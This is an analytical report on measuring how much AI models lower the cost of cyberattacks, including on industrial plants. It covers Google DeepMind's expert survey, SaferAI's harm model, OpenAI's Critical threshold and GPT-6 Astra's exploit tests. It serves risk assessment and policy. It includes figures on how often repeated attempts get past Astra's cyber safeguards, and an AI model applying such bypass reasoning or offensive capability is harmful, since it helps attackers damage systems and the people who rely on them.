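To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of thirteen famous attacks since 2010. These included Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry ransomware worm and the theft of customer data from the credit agency Equifax.

Each expert read a detailed description of two attacks, covering what the attackers did in every phase. They estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI, and what else the attacker would have to buy. They gave ranges, rated their confidence, and also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks and could revise their estimates after seeing each other's reasoning. One expert assessed each of the other six, and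 a colleague commented anonymously.

The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious tools) | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
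| Actions on objectives (the intended effect) | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |

The $525,000 comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the average for that phase falls to $16,500 and the phase's share falls to 11%.

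In the table, making exploitation, delivery, installation, and command and control all free would save about 28% of the cost of the average attack, while making weaponization free would save 36%. These figures don't show that gaining access costs less than building a payload, because weaponization can also include writing an exploit. The researchers don't give separate shares for the two industrial attacks, which are the most relevant here. The average share across the seven phases is about 14%, so their definition lets a phase count as a bottleneck even when it costs less than average.

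The experts also seem to have estimated a very low cost for Stuxnet. Even if the other twelve attacks had cost nothing apart from SolarWinds' final phase, these averages imply that Stuxnet cost at most about $4.3 million, whereas Slayton estimated hundreds of millions.

The two estimates measure different things. The published dollar figures are based on days of labour, so they may leave out equipment such as test centrifuges. The experts also estimated the cost of repeating an attack whose plan they had already read, which leaves out the false starts and much of the intelligence work. Their work is breaking into computers, so they may not know how long centrifuge engineering takes. These costs matter most for a target-specific payload, so the survey is a better guide to ordinary intrusions than to such payloads.

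### From solved puzzles to cheaper attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks from the company Pattern Labs. The model could run up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones.

The model's success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% on developing malware, but only 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Many failures came from small errors in commands or repeating generic strategies. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities" and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

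GPT-6 Astra has since done far better at exploitation than at evasion in Irregular's short tasks. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but exploitation was the 2025 model's weakest skill and is now among the strongest. Defenders who set their priorities by the 2025 results would have prepared for improvement in the wrong skill.

The weakest step in the framework is inferring a saving from a success rate. If a model solves 40% of the tasks in a phase, and the attacker can easily spot its failures and do only the remaining tasks by hand, the phase might become about 40% cheaper. But if one unsolved task still requires a specialist for the whole phase, the saving might be close to zero. Rodriguez and colleagues show possible savings on a colour-coded chart of attacks and phases, but they don't calculate how much the Gemini model would save on any of the thirteen attacks.

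### SaferAI's model of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate harm in dollars. The project comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. For each kind of attack, it multiplies four quantities:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

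In a hypothetical example, 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 groups, five attempts, 8% and $2.5 million, the expected harm triples to $60 million, although no single figure rises by more than 60%.

The model covers nine scenarios:

- phishing by amateurs
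- data theft using bought passwords
- access brokers using infostealers
- denial of service
- ransomware against small companies
- ransomware against large companies
- sabotage of a small infrastructure site
- sabotage of a large infrastructure site
- espionage by the most capable states

In the two sabotage scenarios, skilled attackers enter through the office network and move into the industrial one.

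To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps such as initial access and lateral movement. They estimate each step's chance of success assuming the previous one worked, then multiply these chances together. Small improvements to each step therefore compound. An attack with five steps that each work 60% of the time succeeds about 8% of the time, and raising each step to 70% more than doubles that to 17%.

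The model uses two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. An expert looks at a task, imagines that attackers have an AI system that can solve it and every easier task, and estimates each quantity in the model. For example, the expert might estimate how likely a ransomware group with such a system would be to gain initial access.

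Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached gave estimates, but only for ransomware against small companies. For each of ten quantities at each of five difficulty levels, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two bounds. They then discussed their reasons online and answered again, so each expert gave 50 sets of estimates in each round. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

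A computer then drew thousands of possible values from these ranges to show how uncertain the total was. The calculation is careful, but it can't make the inputs more reliable.

| Link in the model | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI system solves a task | Measurement |
| Which tasks are harder | Fastest human times for Cybench; for BountyBench, rankings by a language model with a partial expert check |
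| Harm without AI | Incident data where they exist, expert review and estimates |
| From a solved task to the chance that a real step works | Judgement |
| From a solved task to the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage | Judgement, with wider disagreement |
| From the separate quantities to total harm | Arithmetic, assuming that every step is necessary and either works or fails |

### How far to trust the estimates

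In seven of the nine scenarios, the model estimated more harm with AI at its October 2025 capabilities than without AI. No single quantity drove the increase in all seven. Estimated harm was higher still at the higher setting, where AI can solve every task in both benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two AI models used to set the October 2025 level, so today's best AI models are probably closer to the higher setting.

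The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, where AI appeared to reduce harm. This was partly because Claude predicted that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Claude also tended to give narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes and lowered the average. Some of the apparent reduction in harm may therefore be an artefact of these narrower ranges.

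For ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts expected much larger increases in total harm than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their estimates also had flaws. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer at every difficulty level.

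For both infrastructure scenarios, the model uses Claude's estimates of uplift for industrial sabotage, with no estimates from a panel of human experts. The benchmarks also test skills only distantly related to sabotage. Cybench covers cryptography, websites, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation, and the hardest BountyBench task used in the model involves PyTorch, a library for building AI systems. An AI system's ability to exploit a flaw in PyTorch is little evidence of whether it can work out how to damage a pump.

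Claude's reasons also suggest that the increase comes at least partly from better access. For large infrastructure, it wrote that current AI couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system that solved every benchmark task probably could, which would make attacks more likely to succeed.

The model also works poorly for attackers who are new to a type of attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody like that attacks such plants today, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by an uplift factor can't give a useful estimate. They also left out scenarios they considered unrealistic, including amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Yet for target-specific payloads, one of the most important questions is whether AI lets people who previously couldn't attack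 a plant do so.

They recommend against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. Their main argument for publishing the figures is that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. That seems right, and it is an advantage over a verbal rating such as "high risk", which can rest on the same guesses without showing them.

### What OpenAI means by Critical

Developers usually rely on thresholds instead of estimating harm. Murray and colleagues describe the typical arrangement as an "if-then" rule, under which a company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. They object that the rule doesn't measure risk, so it can't show how much the safeguards reduce risk or whether they are enough.

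Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits of every severity level "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

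The first condition concerns finding flaws and writing exploits, and the second concerns completing an attack, which could include a payload. Neither requires the attack to have a particular effect, so stealing a database and wrecking a turbine could count equally.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues, distinguishes "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster or more numerous. Both compare an attacker who uses AI to one who doesn't. By contrast, OpenAI's Critical conditions describe what a model can do by itself, so they involve no human attacker and no baseline. A model could meet them and still be of little help to a state agency that already has excellent exploits.

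### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first said in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at that level. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) set out the evidence in more detail.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8 into working exploits. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw, and used that instead.

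OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unknown flaws. This is much better evidence than the perfect score, because the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

OpenAI's own experts supervised the most important tests. They gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened kernel (the core of an operating system), along with standard research tools and web access. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could intervene for safety and check its results, but they couldn't offer ideas or steer the research, so expert guidance doesn't explain why Astra succeeded here when Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

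- Browser: after 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the sandbox, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the released version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
- Operating system: within 12 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control.

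Test conditions may explain some of the difference from Irregular's results. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and let the model work for a day or more. The targets also differed.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit flaws in some very well-protected software. The designation still required judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI describes complete attacks on only two hardened products. Astra also had the source code for both, which an attacker may not have for proprietary equipment. Telling Astra to try again on the official release also gave it useful feedback, though this was a small amount of help compared with finding the flaws.

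The evidence for the second condition was weaker. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, but not reliably. AISI's Zero Energy results are more relevant to that condition, but they came out three months after the designation.

### What the designation says about physical damage

Very little of this evidence concerns target-specific payloads. The new V8 benchmark, the browser test and the operating-system test end when the model can run code or gain control of the computer. An attacker would still have to decide what that code should do. The designation therefore supports the claim that AI is making access cheaper, but doesn't establish that Astra can design a payload that causes a physical effect at a particular plant.

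OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure as one of three catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse, alongside a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system and a multibillion-dollar attack on international finance. For each scenario, it assesses whether Astra makes it easier to discover flaws, develop exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. Those tasks don't include understanding a physical process or fitting a payload to a site, and the system card reports no test of Astra on industrial equipment.

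SRE-Bench comes a little closer to testing the skills needed for target-specific payloads. It measures reverse engineering without source code, and some of its 262 tasks involve firmware. With four tries at each task, Astra fully solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forescout's researchers needed a lot of time to guide Claude through a controller's firmware, so this skill could greatly reduce the work of fitting an exploit to a new device. But a controller's firmware doesn't show what happens to the plant when a valve closes.

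A model could therefore reach Critical without any unusual knowledge of process engineering. Another model might be very good at turning stolen plant documents into plans for sabotage but stay below the threshold because it can't break into hardened targets by itself. Someone who already had access to the plant might find the second model more useful.

### Attackers' motives and defenders' responses

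Many capability scores can overstate the risk because harm also requires somebody who wants to cause it and a defender who fails to stop them. Murray and colleagues make this criticism of relying on benchmarks, and it applies strongly to industrial attacks. Attackers could already disrupt many exposed devices with little skill, but they seldom seem to. If the profit motive or fear of retaliation is holding them back, a more capable model won't change much.

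Their own model partly addresses the problem by including the numbers of attackers and attempts. In none of the nine scenarios did extra attempts per attacker account for the largest share of the change. Claude explained that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. But the model leaves out new defences, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. If AI doubled attackers' chance of success and better defences then halved it, the model would still show a doubling.

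It also leaves out AI developers' safeguards and assumes that attackers can use the AI system's full capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That chance is hard to estimate from published refusal rates. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. The released product has further protections, which would lower that figure, but an attack may need many answers.

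These are good reasons not to treat a capability score as a forecast, but they don't justify waiting for real attacks before acting, especially where attacks are rare. Rosso and colleagues found four attacks between 2010 and 2020 that required detailed knowledge of both the control system and the process, or about 0.36 a year. If AI doubled that rate and attacks occurred independently, the chance of seeing none in two years would be 23%, compared with 48% at the old rate. Two years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the rate hadn't doubled. A doubling of ransomware attacks would be visible much sooner because they are so common.

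Murray and colleagues add that trials with people can only measure AI systems that already exist, while estimates tied to benchmarks can be made for future ones. These early estimates help developers prepare only if the benchmark measures the relevant capability. For example, testing browser exploits a year in advance gives little warning about sabotage that depends on process knowledge.

Acting too early also has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by defenders. Developers therefore need assessments specific enough to show which safeguards each capability requires.

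### What an assessor has to specify

Two assessors can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they are considering different attacks. The table lists what each assessor would have to state, with OpenAI's browser test of Astra as an example.

| To specify | Question to answer | OpenAI's browser test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who is using the AI, with what skills, money and motive? | No human attacker; the model worked almost alone |
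| Target | Which system or site, and how typical is it? | The official release of one hardened browser |
| Baseline | What could the attacker do without this AI? | No comparison reported |
| Component | Access, generic payload, device-specific code, site intelligence or process knowledge? | Access |
| Help supplied | What did the testers provide that an attacker would need to obtain? | Source code, research tools and feedback on the first exploit |
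| Success measure | What result counts, and how reliably must it occur? | Running code outside the sandbox; no success rate reported |
| Defender | Which protections and people can respond? | The browser's own protections; no security team described |
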